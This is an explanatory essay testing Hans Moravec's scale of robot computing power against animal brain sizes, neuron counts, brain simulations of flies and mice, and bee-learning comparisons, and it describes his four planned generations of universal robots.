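Brain weight reproduces Moravec's scale better overall than neuron count. Estimates from weight fall within a factor of five of his figures, except for the guppy's later figure, whereas neuron count gives a honeybee about 80 times the computing power of his insect. Neuron count is better for the mouse. Both rules fit the monkey and the human, but the human fit is no evidence for either because both rates come from his calculation for the human brain.

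The rules give different results for small animals because their brains have more tightly packed neurons. A guppy has about 900,000 neurons in each milligram of brain and a human about 57,000. The weight rule implies that a guppy neuron performs about 55 instructions a second and a human neuron nearly 900. Moravec expected a large neuron to do more computing than a small one, but he had no measurement to show that the difference is sixteenfold.

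Neither brain weight nor neuron count reliably puts humans at the top. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons. Its brain is about three times as large as a human's and has about three times as many neurons, so by either rule, matching an elephant would take about three times as much computing power as matching a person. But 97.5 per cent of the elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement, which leaves only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* reports a brain weight of 2,684 grams and 57.5 billion neurons, which places the whale above a person by weight but below by neuron count.

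### Insects and guppies that changed size

Moravec also used the animals' names loosely. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, a summary of his book (Moravec, 1998), refers to "insect brainpower of 1 MIPS". He put a housefly at 100 MIPS, and the insectlike robots of the 1999 article had 10. In 2000 he compared 10 MIPS to "the tiniest fish, or middling insects", and in 2003 he thought personal computers, then at about 1,000 MIPS, were "just a match for insect nervous systems".

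Some of this spread reflects real differences between insects. Wasps of the genus *Megaphragma* have about 10,000 brain cells or fewer, yet they can fly, mate and find a host. At 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, they need at most about 10 MIPS. A cockroach has about 1.2 million neurons and would need 1,200 MIPS. Insects therefore span at least a hundredfold range of computing power, which is wider than the gap between Moravec's lizard and mouse.

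The guppy's figures are harder to justify. Moravec gave it 1,000 MIPS in 1999 and a brain of 0.01 gram in 2003. When he updated the *Scientific American* article in 2008, he changed these to 10,000 MIPS and 0.1 gram, in effect giving the guppy the goldfish's brain from the 1999 version. The guppies that Marhounová and colleagues weighed had brains of 3.8 to 6.4 milligrams, so Moravec's figure was about twice the measured weight in 2003 and about twenty times the measured weight in 2008.

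Good desktop computers had meanwhile gone from about 1,000 MIPS to more than 10,000. In both versions Moravec said a guppy's mental power would be enough to guide a working robot reliably through unfamiliar surroundings, so his estimate of the computing power such a robot needed had risen tenfold. This makes the guppy label a poor way to check his forecasts, because a robot that matched a guppy by the 1999 figure had only a tenth of a guppy's power by the 2008 figure. He also raised the lizard's figure in the update but left the mouse's and the monkey's unchanged.

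### The scale of nature

Aristotle arranged living things in a single line from lower to higher, the *scala naturae* or scale of nature. In 1969 the psychologists William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell complained that their colleagues still relied on this idea when comparing animals' minds. Dewey (2007) explains the objection with the series rat, cat, monkey, human. Cats did not descend from rats, nor monkeys from cats, so there is no reason to expect a slightly cleverer rat to think like a cat. Each of these animals has evolved separately for millions of years and thinks in its own way.

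The same objection applies to Moravec's series of lizard, mouse, monkey and human. The ancestors of mammals separated from those of lizards more than 300 million years ago, so lizards are our distant cousins and have had as long to evolve as we have.

A related mistake is to think of the human brain as newer layers built over a reptile's brain. In the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's "triune brain" theory, people have a reptile's brain for instinct, an early mammal's brain around it for things like maternal care and play, and a newer outer layer for language and thought. Joseph Cesario and two colleagues criticized this kind of thinking in their 2020 paper *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*. In the abstract, which appears in New Savanna's *Stop calling it the lizard brain* (2022), they wrote that the belief that evolution added new structures on top of old ones, each bringing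 more complex abilities, had long been discredited. Reptiles have counterparts of the structures that MacLean thought only mammals had, but in different sizes and proportions, according to *Art therapy and neuroscience*.

Moravec's plan adds abilities to robots in layers. His lizard-level machine follows fixed programs, his mouse-level machine learns from experience, and his human-level machine reasons. A robot therefore needs 10,000 times an insect's computing power before it learns from experience. This order describes the animals poorly, though it may be a sensible one for writing software. Bees, for example, can learn far more than their place on the scale implies. In 1978 Moravec thought that a bee's million neurons allowed only "fast and interesting, but stereotyped, behavior". Bumblebees have since learned to roll a ball to a target for sugar water, some by watching another bee do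 it.

Birds are a bigger problem for the ranking. Songbirds and parrots have about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same size, according to *Bird brains*. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, ravens do about as well as great apes on a range of tests. Yet a raven's brain weighs only about 14 grams, so it rates 700,000 MIPS by Moravec's rule, a seventh of his figure for a monkey. A chimpanzee, whose brain is a third the size of a human's, would rate some 25 million. Counting neurons instead of weighing the brain raises the raven to about 2 million MIPS, still well below the monkey. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence* cites many studies showing that complex thinking doesn't require a primate's brain or even a mammal's.

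Reptiles don't fit the order neatly either. Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues assembled neuron counts for 251 species of reptiles, birds and mammals in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes* (2022). A 90-kilogram Nile crocodile has 83 million neurons, about half as many as a goldcrest, a bird that weighs less than 5 grams. The Asian water monitor, a large lizard, has 78 million, slightly more than a mouse, so a ranking by neuron count would put it level with Moravec's mouse.

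Moravec's 1978 essay describes intelligent animals outside the human line of descent, including an octopus that pulled the cork out of a fishbowl to get at the lobster inside, and crows that can recognise up to seven objects without counting, compared with three or four for people. He noted that birds solve some learning problems with parts of the forebrain that mammals don't have. He concluded that intelligence had evolved independently more than once, and so was probably easier to build than people assumed. The essay includes a branching family tree of intelligent animals, but his later scale of robots leaves out the octopus and the crow and follows a single line ending with humans.

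### A rough order of difficulty

Moravec could reply that he was planning robots and had no need to rank animals' minds. In 1991 he claimed only "a loose parallel" with the evolution of animal intelligence. He wanted a series of machines, each useful in itself and each a basis for the next. Our ancestors show that at least one such series is possible. As he wrote in 2000, natural intelligence "evolved in small steps through a chain of viable organisms". In the exchange published as Hanson and Moravec (1998), he argued that most human intuition is unconscious, and that building robots in stages modelled on the brain's evolution would provide "the necessary foundation" for full intelligence.

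On this reading, the lizard and the mouse represent ancestors whose brains nobody can now weigh. Moravec's 2003 chart supports this because it lists each animal with the date when something similar first appeared in the fossil record. Moravec also used these dates to estimate how long robot development would take. The first animals with nervous systems appeared about 550 million years ago, and animals with brains as capable as a guppy's appeared perhaps 200 million years later. Robots had made similar progress in about 20 years. If evolutionary time is a rough measure of engineering difficulty, robots should need about 35 years to match the remaining 350 million years of evolution.

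Three years earlier, Moravec had reached the same rate, ten million times the speed of evolution, by comparing neurons with bits of computer memory. Wormlike animals with perhaps a few hundred neurons lived more than 570 million years ago, and apes with 20 billion neurons appeared about 30 million years ago. The first electromechanical computers, built around 1940, had a few hundred bits of storage, and some personal computers had tens of billions by 2000. He admitted that matching one bit to one neuron was arbitrary, but pointed out that a different match would leave the rate of growth unchanged. The comparison doesn't show how fast robots' abilities grew, because it measures only memory.

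Evolutionary time is a weak guide to difficulty in any case. Kverková and colleagues found only four major jumps in neuron numbers relative to body size in over 300 million years: in the first birds, the first mammals, the primates, and a group of birds that includes songbirds, parrots and owls. They found none in reptiles other than birds. The researchers suggest that warm blood explains this difference. Neurons use energy even at rest, and an animal that already burns a lot of food to keep warm can more easily fuel extra ones. If so, reptiles' brains stayed small because large ones needed too much energy, and the long time before mice evolved is weak evidence of how hard a mouse is to design.

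The order is easier to defend than the timing. In reply to Hodos and Campbell, the psychologist Gary Greenberg defended a modified scale of nature based on levels of integration, arguing that complexity can indicate evolutionary progress and that comparative psychology still needed such a scale. *Five Breakthroughs* proposes an ordered series of brain changes, from the earliest animals with a left and a right side to the first humans, and describes how later changes depended on earlier ones. If abilities do build on each other like this, engineers may have to develop some of them in the same order.

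There is also some evidence that animals with bigger brains learn better than others of their species. Researchers bred guppies for large or small brains for five generations. The large-brained females had 12 per cent more neurons, and in earlier experiments fish from the large-brained lines had done better at learning mazes and at adjusting when the rewarded choice changed. By contrast, *When larger brains do not have more neurons* found that among 19 mice, those with bigger brains did not have more neurons, and those with more brain cells tended to have smaller cells.

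This defence supports Moravec's levels as a possible order of work for roboticists, but not as a ranking of intelligence, because a path that leads to humans doesn't show where other animals, such as ravens, would rank.

### Giving machines the animals' tests

Giving machines and animals the same tests compares them more directly. Animal-AI, a project begun at Cambridge and Imperial College London, adapts experiments from animal psychology to a simulated arena. A program controls a simple body and must reach food, for example by going round a barrier or remembering which wall the food rolled behind. The project's 2019 competition used 900 tests the entrants had not seen, and the winning program passed fewer than half.

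In 2022 Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues gave some of the tests to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the programs. The children and the programs did about equally well at basic navigation. The programs were much worse than the children at detours and at keeping track of food that had gone out of sight, and both groups did badly at using tools. In 2024 researchers connected large language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to the same arena. The models could do some of the tasks without special training, but the children still did better. AI has improved a great deal since then, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

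The 2022 results loosely fit Moravec's order because the programs could find their way around before they could keep track of hidden food. But neither comparison included a lizard, a mouse or a monkey, so the scores can't place a program at any of his levels.

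## What do attempts to copy insect and mouse brains say about the numbers?

Another way to check Moravec's figures is to simulate a brain and measure how much computing it takes. Researchers now simulate the whole nervous system of a fruit fly neuron by neuron, and a Japanese supercomputer has run a detailed model of a mouse's cortex. Moravec put a housefly at about 100 MIPS and a mouse at 100,000. His figures are for imitating what a brain does, whereas most brain simulations emulate its internal workings, so they should need more computing.

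### Why a copy costs more than an imitation

Emulating the retina takes more computation than imitating its output, because an emulation has to work out the signal of every cell. The retina has about 100 cells for every fibre in the optic nerve, and Moravec's imitation produces one fibre's signal with 1,000 instructions a second. If an emulation updates each cell a thousand times a second, it makes 100,000 updates a second per fibre, and each update takes several instructions.

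Moravec's average for the whole brain, 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, is higher but still too low for a simulation, as he recognised. It allows about one instruction for each of the 1,000 moments a second when a neuron might fire. That instruction would have to add up the incoming signals, let the old ones fade and work out whether the neuron fires.

Replacing groups of neurons with a program may save less computing power in insects than in larger animals. Moravec thought each insect neuron has its own special connections and function. If so, a program that replaces a thousand of them at once, as his estimate assumes, must reproduce a thousand different functions.

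### The fruit fly's wiring diagram

In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram, or connectome, of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model the same year. Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, give the two equations that govern each neuron:

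dv/dt = (g − v) / 20 ms

dg/dt = −g / 5 ms

Here v is the neuron's voltage and g is the input it has recently received. Each pulse from another neuron raises or lowers g, and the change is larger when more synapses connect the two neurons. When v passes 7 millivolts, the neuron fires, v and g return to zero, and the neuron does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds.

The computer solves these equations in steps of a tenth of a millisecond, or 10,000 times a second. Each update takes roughly ten arithmetic operations, so each neuron needs about 100,000 operations a second and the whole brain needs about 14,000 MIPS. At Moravec's rate the same neurons would need 140 MIPS, about a hundredth as much. Wang and colleagues also ran the model in steps of one millisecond, with broadly similar firing rates, and that version needs only about ten times Moravec's figure.

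Besides doing arithmetic, the machine has to deliver each pulse to other neurons, in some cases nearly 10,000 of them. Simulating one second of activity in the fly brain with Brian 2, a standard simulator for ordinary computers, took 4.4 seconds when a few hundred neurons were active and 14 seconds when every neuron fired 40 times a second. Twelve of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for this kind of network, took 0.05 and 5.8 seconds in the same two cases.

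The hardware has since become much smaller. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a male fly's entire nervous system of 166,700 neurons on one low-cost reprogrammable chip. The chip simulated 100 milliseconds of activity in an average of 87 milliseconds, though it fell behind real time when the input was very bright. Ye used pictures of handwritten digits as input, so the experiment tested the chip's speed and not whether the simulation behaves like a fly.

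The fly model reproduces some behaviour without training. When its sugar-sensing neurons fire, the activity spreads to a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues, 2026) reports that experiments on living flies confirmed most of the model's predictions about which neurons drive feeding and grooming.

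### Fly brains in simulated bodies

Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a demonstration that joined Shiu's model to a simulated body with 87 joints. The fly followed taste cues to food, stopped to clean its antennae when virtual dust built up, and then ate.

Separate controllers moved the legs, using signals from the brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, the program read a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, then sent the controllers signals for speed and turning. The team had adapted these controllers from ones trained to imitate a walking fly. Eon Systems compares this to predicting a car's path from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. The fly's simulated vision had little effect on its behavior.

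Newer wiring diagrams include the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so a simulation can follow signals to the motor neurons. Minnick and colleagues put an untrained network of 172,433 neurons into the same kind of body and tested it in arenas with walls and odour sources. It reached 95 per cent of the sources, but 18 per cent when they shuffled the connections while keeping the number and signs of each neuron's links.

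In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias (2026) disputes what this result means. He rebuilt the experiment and found that a hand-written rule handled the navigation, while the network supplied only a number for how attractive the smell was. Both findings may be right, since a shuffled network could give the rule a wrong number and so cause bad steering. But if Muñoz Arias is right, the wiring did much less of the steering than the 95 per cent suggests.

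Muñoz Arias's own simulations used two complete fly nervous systems, one female and one male. Sugar made both simulated flies extend the proboscis, and pushing a leg joint set off a reflex that resisted the push. Neither fly could hold itself up, coordinate its six legs or fly stably. He had to add engineered controllers for walking and flight, which the simulated nervous system could steer.

Training can fill some of these gaps. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026) reports on a machine-learning model from the Janelia research campus that links the fly's wiring diagram to each of its 96 leg muscles. When the researchers prompted the digital fly to walk left or right, some of the neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord showed activity like that of living flies making similar movements.

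That comparison with living neurons is important because realistic movement alone proves little. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and three colleagues (2026) connected a worm's wiring diagram to a fly's body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The result walked much like a fly, even though worms have no legs. Hobbyists' demonstrations are even weaker evidence. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined a wave of videos in which fly brains seemed to play computer games. He found that most of those whose code he could locate had no full loop from sensation to movement.

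By the same count as before, simulating the whole nervous system in tenth-of-a-millisecond steps takes about 17,000 MIPS. If that is enough to make a fly extend its proboscis to sugar, the reflex needs at most 17,000 MIPS and may need far less. The simulations don't set an upper limit for walking or flying, because the wiring alone produced neither.

The failures don't show that a fly needs more computing power, either. Minnick and colleagues traced several of them to missing or mistaken biology, which a faster computer would not correct. In a real fly, the neuron that triggers an escape jump is linked to a leg motor neuron partly by electrical junctions, which the diagram omits. The simulated signal got through only after the researchers added a connection by hand. In the simulation, a smell also set off 68 per cent of the cells in a part of the brain used for learning, compared with 5 to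 10 per cent in a living fly. The share stayed that high until the researchers cut the strength of one group of connections to 15 per cent.

### A mouse's cortex on a supercomputer

In 2025 Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues simulated a mouse's entire cortex on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Their model had 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to the website of Neulite, the simulation program. It divided each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity, as GeekWire reported.

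Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimate in *CerebroSim* that the simulation ran at 7.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it kept up that rate for the 32 seconds it took to simulate one second of mouse time, it used about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations. A real-time version would need about 230 billion MIPS, if one floating-point operation counts as one instruction. That is more than two million times Moravec's figure for a mouse, even though the cortex has only about 10 million of the mouse brain's 70 million neurons.

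An earlier simulation of similar size needed far less computing power because it was less detailed. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) describes an IBM model with 8 million neurons and 6,300 synapses per neuron. The model used one-millisecond steps and took ten seconds to simulate one second, with neurons firing about once a second on average. If each neuron update took ten operations, as in the fly model, the updates would need 80,000 MIPS. Delivering 50 billion pulses a second, at one operation each, would add 50,000 MIPS. The total of 130,000 MIPS is close to Moravec's figure for a whole mouse.

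| Simulation | Neurons | Operations per neuron, per simulated second | Multiple of Moravec's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly brain, 1 ms steps | 139,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| IBM's mouse-sized cortex | 8 million | 16,000 | 16 |
| Fly brain, 0.1 ms steps | 139,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 26 million |

All four are rough estimates, but no plausible error would close the gap between Fugaku and the rest. Detailed models require far more calculation. The fly model has two equations per neuron, while *CoreNEURON* (2019) describes a detailed model of part of the cortex that averages about 20,000 per neuron. With as much computing power per neuron as the Fugaku simulation, even a fruit fly's brain would need more than 3 billion MIPS.

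The computing power an emulation needs therefore depends much more on the level of detail than on the animal, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Behaviour could help to settle this, but the simulated mouse cortex had no body to control. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that it also lacked learning, the effects of chemicals that adjust the brain's activity, and detailed sensory input. He thought a whole macaque brain could fit on Fugaku, but said that running such a model would not make it accurate or complete. The Fugaku simulation showed that a very detailed mouse cortex takes a lot of computing power to simulate, but not how much a machine would need to act like a mouse.

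### Imitating insects on small machines

An engineer who wants only an insect's abilities can leave out most of its brain. Opteran, which bases robot navigation on honeybees, takes this approach. James Marshall, who has studied bee brains at the University of Sheffield, argued in Fortune (2022) that bees can do much of what people want from autonomous robots, including navigating and avoiding collisions, with only about a million neurons. Researchers have also run insect-inspired navigation circuits on BrainScaleS-2, a chip modelled on nervous tissue, according to *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026).

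Marshall was also senior author of a study of how bees recognise patterns such as those in flowers. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* explains that a bee's movements in flight shape the signals from its eyes, making useful features easier to pick out. A robot that moved this way might need less computing power to see. Yale Scientific points out that the study's model reduces the mushroom body, a part of the bee's brain important for learning and memory, to a single neuron. The model also scans pictures in straight lines, while real bees fly much more complicated paths.

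Moravec had savings of this kind in mind, but a system that only navigates or recognises patterns can't test his figure for a whole insect. That would take a machine that also finds food, escapes predators and mates. In *How Smart Can an Apple IIe Be?* (2008), Keith Wiley rated his desktop computer at about 10,000 MIPS, a hundred times his reading of Moravec's figure for a spider, and saw no sign that it could behave like an insect. He blamed the software, and guessed that AI researchers could not have programmed a perfect robotic housefly with a 2008 processor. He also expected the right program, once found, to need much less computing than Moravec thought.

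### Bees and image classifiers

In 2021 Eleni Shor, an intern at Open Philanthropy, checked a claim by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that computer vision programs with about as much computing power as a bee were also about as good at seeing. *How does bee learning compare with machine learning*, which Shor posted as guicost, compares bees with a computer program on the same kind of task.

The bees' results came from a 2004 experiment in which each bee flew into a maze, saw a sample picture, and then chose among four others, one of which led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes. The experimenters trained the bees to find an exact match, then tested them with new pictures in which only the category matched. The bees chose correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Shor estimated that this was equivalent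 to 55 per cent with five choices. She compared that with an image classifier that scored 73 per cent on five choices after seeing one example of each, though the classifier's pictures may have been easier to tell apart.

The classifier needed about 20 million floating-point operations per picture. For the bee, Shor used Carlsmith's method for the human brain and got about 13 billion FLOP/s for a million neurons and a billion synapses. She assigned a third of this to the task and guessed that a bee takes five seconds to choose. That gives about 20 billion operations, a thousand times as many as the classifier needed.

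Much of that gap comes from how Shor estimated the bee's computing power. At Moravec's 1,000 instructions a second per neuron, a bee has 1,000 MIPS. Using a third of that for five seconds takes 1.7 billion instructions, about 80 times the classifier's total. If the bee instead had the 10 MIPS that Moravec gave insectlike robots in 1999, it would use 17 million instructions, slightly fewer than the classifier.

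The comparison is also unfair to bees. They use the same part of the brain for many other things, and a bee that flies to the wrong picture may have recognised the right one. The classifier's total excludes the computing used to train it, and Shor thought bees learn from far fewer examples. Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, guessed that a fairer comparison would shrink the gap by a factor of 50, from 1,000 to 20. The same correction applied to the gap of 80 would leave the classifier and the 1,000-MIPS bee nearly equal.

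## What was each generation of robots supposed to be able to do?

Moravec distinguished the four generations of universal robot by software as well as computing power, and the designs hardly changed in twenty years. *Mind Children* (1988) already proposed software for "conditioning, feeling, and imagery", according to Kirkus Reviews. The same four machines appear in the 2008 update of his *Scientific American* article. In 1991 Moravec explained the first three generations using the example of a robot that makes beef Stroganoff in its owner's kitchen and bangs its elbow while chopping the meat.

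### The lizard robot: a fixed program

Moravec wanted the first universal robot to cross rough ground, climb stairs, and find and handle most objects. He expected it to have wheels, because legs use too much power. Hitachi had already built a vehicle with five wheels on telescoping stalks, which climbed stairs by lifting one wheel at a time. The robot would have two or more arms with dexterous hands. It would use a wide-angle sensor to monitor its surroundings and a narrower, more precise one to find the object to pick up.

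Moravec gave this robot the brain power of a reptile and "the personality of a washing machine". Its owner would load a program for each job, such as tuning up one particular make of car or cooking a gourmet meal from fresh ingredients. Each program is mainly a list of steps. The robot can look for the beef, adjust its reach and deal with any problem the programmer foresaw, but it can't change the list. If a cabinet is too close to the chopping board, the robot hits its elbow at every meal until the owner finds it somewhere else to work or persuades the software company to fix the program.

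Even this simple list was a step up from some insectlike robots. Moravec's encyclopaedia article *robotics* (2003) describes the machines that Rodney Brooks began building at MIT in the mid-1980s, which had no model of their surroundings. Networks of small programs connected their sensors to their motors, and each program produced one behaviour, such as turning away from an obstacle. The Roomba vacuum cleaner, from a company Brooks co-founded, covers a floor with a mix of such behaviours. Moravec thought many insects work largely this way, but he objected that the approach gives programmers no direct way to specify a long sequence of actions, such as a recipe.

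### The mouse robot: weights, pain and pleasure

The mouse robot's program has alternatives at every step, such as A1, A2 or A3, then B1, B2 or B3. In the Stroganoff program, A1 might be to chop with the right hand and A2 to chop with the left. Each alternative has a numerical weight that represents how desirable it is. Other programs, which Moravec later called conditioning modules, run alongside and detect certain events. When the robot hits or breaks something, a "pain" module lowers the weights of the alternatives the robot has just used. When the robot finishes a job quickly or keeps its batteries charged, a "pleasure" module raises them.

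As an invented example, suppose the robot chooses each hand with a probability proportional to its weight. A collision halves the weight of the hand the robot used, and a meal without a collision adds 1 to it. The weights start at 8 for the right hand and 2 for the left.

| Meal | Hand used | Result | Right-hand weight | Left-hand weight | Chance of using the right hand next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
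| Start | | | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| 1 | Right | Bangs elbow | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | Right | Bangs elbow | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | Left | No collision | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| 4 | Right | Bangs elbow | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| 5 | Left | No collision | 1 | 4 | 20% |

After five meals, the robot usually chops with its left hand, but it has learned nothing about cabinets. In a kitchen with a cabinet on the other side, it would still start with its left hand and have to bang its left elbow a few times before switching hands.

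The pain module also lowers weights that had nothing to do with the collision. If the robot picked up the large knife just before it hit the cabinet, the weight for that knife falls too. That weight recovers only because the robot also uses the knife at meals without a collision, so learning takes many repetitions. Giving each step its own weights keeps the problem small. A recipe with ten steps and three alternatives at each has 59,049 possible versions but only 30 weights. But separate weights can't record that two choices work well only in combination.

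An owner could train the robot directly if its modules produced pleasure in response to the word "good" and pain in response to "bad". Moravec thought a robot with enough alternatives at each step could slowly learn new tasks this way, as a small mammal does. He also expected each robot's modules and surroundings to give it a distinct character.

AI researchers now call this general method reinforcement learning. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and adjusts itself to favour the actions that bring more reward. Working out which of many earlier actions led to the result is still a central difficulty. Moravec's design differs most in having programmers write out every alternative in advance. A modern system usually trains a neural network, which can produce movements that nobody listed.

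### The monkey robot: rehearsal

Learning by collision is slow and can damage the kitchen. The monkey robot therefore has a simulator, a software model of its surroundings and its own body, where it practices making the Stroganoff many times before cooking it for real. Whenever the simulated elbow hits the simulated cabinet, the pain module changes the weights as it would after a real collision. With the invented numbers, the five meals in the table become rehearsals, and the robot cooks its first real meal with weights of 1 and 4. It still has a one-in-five chance of using the wrong hand, which more rehearsals would reduce.

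Moravec suggested that the robot could also use the simulator after a job to replay what it had done and try variations. It might even invent its own programs, if a simpler program checked how close each simulated attempt came to the goal and supplied the "good" and "bad" signals in place of the owner.

Rehearsal helps only if the simulation is accurate, so the robot has to know roughly what a closed cupboard contains and how hard to turn a tap before it touches either. Moravec compared this knowledge to people's instincts for when a height is dangerous or how hard to throw a stone. By 1999 he wanted the simulator to include cultural facts, such as an object's name, value, purpose and proper place, and psychological ones, such as the goals, beliefs, feelings and preferences of people and other robots. He expected the work to take thousands of programmers, as well as robots sent out to gather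 experience. The simulator would keep correcting itself against real events and would let a robot learn a skill by imitation.

Moravec's boldest claim about this generation, based on the psychological facts, was that its robots would have "a kind of consciousness". In *Robots Among Us*, Moravec (1999) imagines someone asking a robot why there are candles on the table. The robot consults its simulation of the house, its owner and itself, and "honestly" answers that it set them out because its owner enjoys dining by candlelight and it likes to please its owner. More questions would reveal the rest of a simple inner life, limited to the people and situations in its work area.

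For the monkey robot, liking to please its owner presumably means having a pleasure module that responds when the owner seems happy, and a model of itself that includes this fact. The mouse robot could have the same module and set out the same candles, but it would have no model from which to explain why. The monkey robot's explanation is true only if its model of itself matches what drives its choices. A robot whose weights favoured candles for some forgotten reason might still say that it likes to please its owner. The example describes a machine that can report on itself, but the design doesn't settle whether such a machine would feel anything.

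The nearest modern equivalent of the simulator is a world model, a program that predicts how a machine's surroundings will change, particularly in response to its own actions. Some systems practise inside a world model, much as Moravec's robot rehearses in its simulator. Their models are mostly neural networks trained on recorded experience, so his expectation that the simulator would take thousands of programmers is an example of the misjudgement he admitted in 2026.

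### The human-level robot: reasoning about the simulation

Programs that reason existed long before robots that could see, but they had no contact with the things they reasoned about. Moravec gave the example of a medical program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it has no model of people, diseases or bicycles. A human has to enter the symptoms and carry out the treatment. Connecting a camera to such a program doesn't help, because the program needs a few clear, correct facts and a camera produces a large amount of unreliable data.

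The monkey robot's simulator turns what the sensors detect into orderly facts, such as that a knife is on the countertop or that the robot is holding a cup. It also turns a conclusion about the knife into a movement of the arm. Moravec called it "a two-way conduit between symbolic descriptions and physical reality". The human-level robot is a monkey robot with a powerful reasoning program added.

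The reasoning program can also use the simulator to test its ideas. Moravec compared this to a program that Herbert Gelernter wrote at IBM in 1959 to prove theorems in geometry. Before trying to prove a general statement, the program checked it on a particular diagram, described by coordinates. If two angles were unequal in the diagram, the program did not try to prove that they were always equal, which saved an enormous amount of work. A robot could check a plan in the same way, by running a few examples in its simulator and dropping the plan if they failed.

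Moravec reserved the ability to "abstract and generalize" for the fourth generation, the human-level robots. His Stroganoff example can illustrate this ability, although he did not extend it to this generation himself. The monkey robot finds out by rehearsal that chopping with its right hand goes wrong in this kitchen, and it has to rehearse again to find out whether rolling pastry does too. The human-level robot could work out that its elbow needs a certain amount of room, and apply that rule to pastry, whisking and every other kitchen with a low cabinet. Moravec was sure that such robots, properly educated, would outperform people at everything.

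### Why should each design need that much power?

Moravec changed the computing figures several times while the designs stayed the same. The table gives them in MIPS.

| Generation | 1991 | 1999 | 2003 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Mouse | | 100,000 | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| Monkey | | 5 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Human | | 100 million | 300 million | 100 million |

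The 2003 figures don't follow from the estimate in the same article. Moravec equates a 1,500-gram human brain with almost 100 million MIPS of computing power, but he gives the human-level robot 300 million.

The lizard's figure has the best support, because it rests partly on experience with robots. In 1991 Moravec estimated from existing research that navigating, locating objects and controlling an arm would take 1,000 MIPS. He later gave the more specific example of programs that pick parts out of a jumbled bin, which he said needed about an hour at 10 MIPS. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 5,000-MIPS computer would execute in about seven seconds and a 20,000-MIPS computer in about two. To find a knife in a drawer at a reasonable speed, a robot therefore needs something like the lizard's computing power, at least with the programs of the 1990s.

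Computing power doesn't determine what a robot can do. In a talk in 2000, Moravec assigned tens of thousands of MIPS to both a froglike robot with several programs and a lizardlike one that could do most simple chores. *Universal Robots* (Moravec, 1998) describes a vacuum cleaner whose 1,000 MIPS gave it the spatial sense of a very small lizard, but a year later Moravec matched 1,000 MIPS to a guppy.

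The mouse robot's requirement of 100,000 MIPS is much harder to explain. Updating a million of its weights once a second, with a few instructions each, would take only a few MIPS. In 1958 Arthur Samuel's checkers program ran on a computer of less than 1 MIPS and learned to score positions well enough to beat a Connecticut champion.

Moravec argued that learning becomes more important as computers get faster, because larger programs have more settings than programmers can adjust by hand. Programs that read printed text relied on hand-made rules at 10 MIPS, and trainable ones appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II, which learned to recognise speech from hundreds of hours of recordings, ran on about 115 MIPS. But these programs used far less computing power than Moravec's lizard-level robots, which supposedly cannot yet learn on the job. He also pointed out that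 a factory could train a program on a computer 1,000 times as powerful as the robot's own and copy the result into every robot, so a robot needs much less power to use a learned skill than the factory needed to teach it. The mouse-level robot may need its extra power for perception, since a module can't penalise a breakage it fails to detect, but that doesn't explain why it would need any particular amount.

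The monkey robot has a clearer need for more power. In 1999, Moravec allowed it 50 times the mouse robot's computing power. If simulating a second of cooking takes as much computing as controlling the robot for a second, that computer could rehearse a half-hour recipe about 50 times in half an hour. A robot whose owner let it rehearse overnight could manage with less power, and a more detailed simulation would need more. In 1991, Moravec wrote only that the simulator would require another big increase.

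The last step, from monkey to human, fits Moravec's own views least well. He held that reasoning takes little computing compared with seeing and moving, yet adding a reasoning program to the monkey robot raises its requirement from 5 million MIPS to 100 million. He based the 100 million figure on the weight of the human brain, and would have given the same figure for any other design he thought could match a person. Reasoning about everyday life may still need much more computing than solving a geometry problem, because it involves far more facts and each can interact with all the others. Moravec mentions Cyc, a Texas project to write down common-sense knowledge, which its developers expected to run to more than 100 million statements. A robot that also tests each idea in its simulator would need still more power.

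## What dates did Moravec give, and how did they move?

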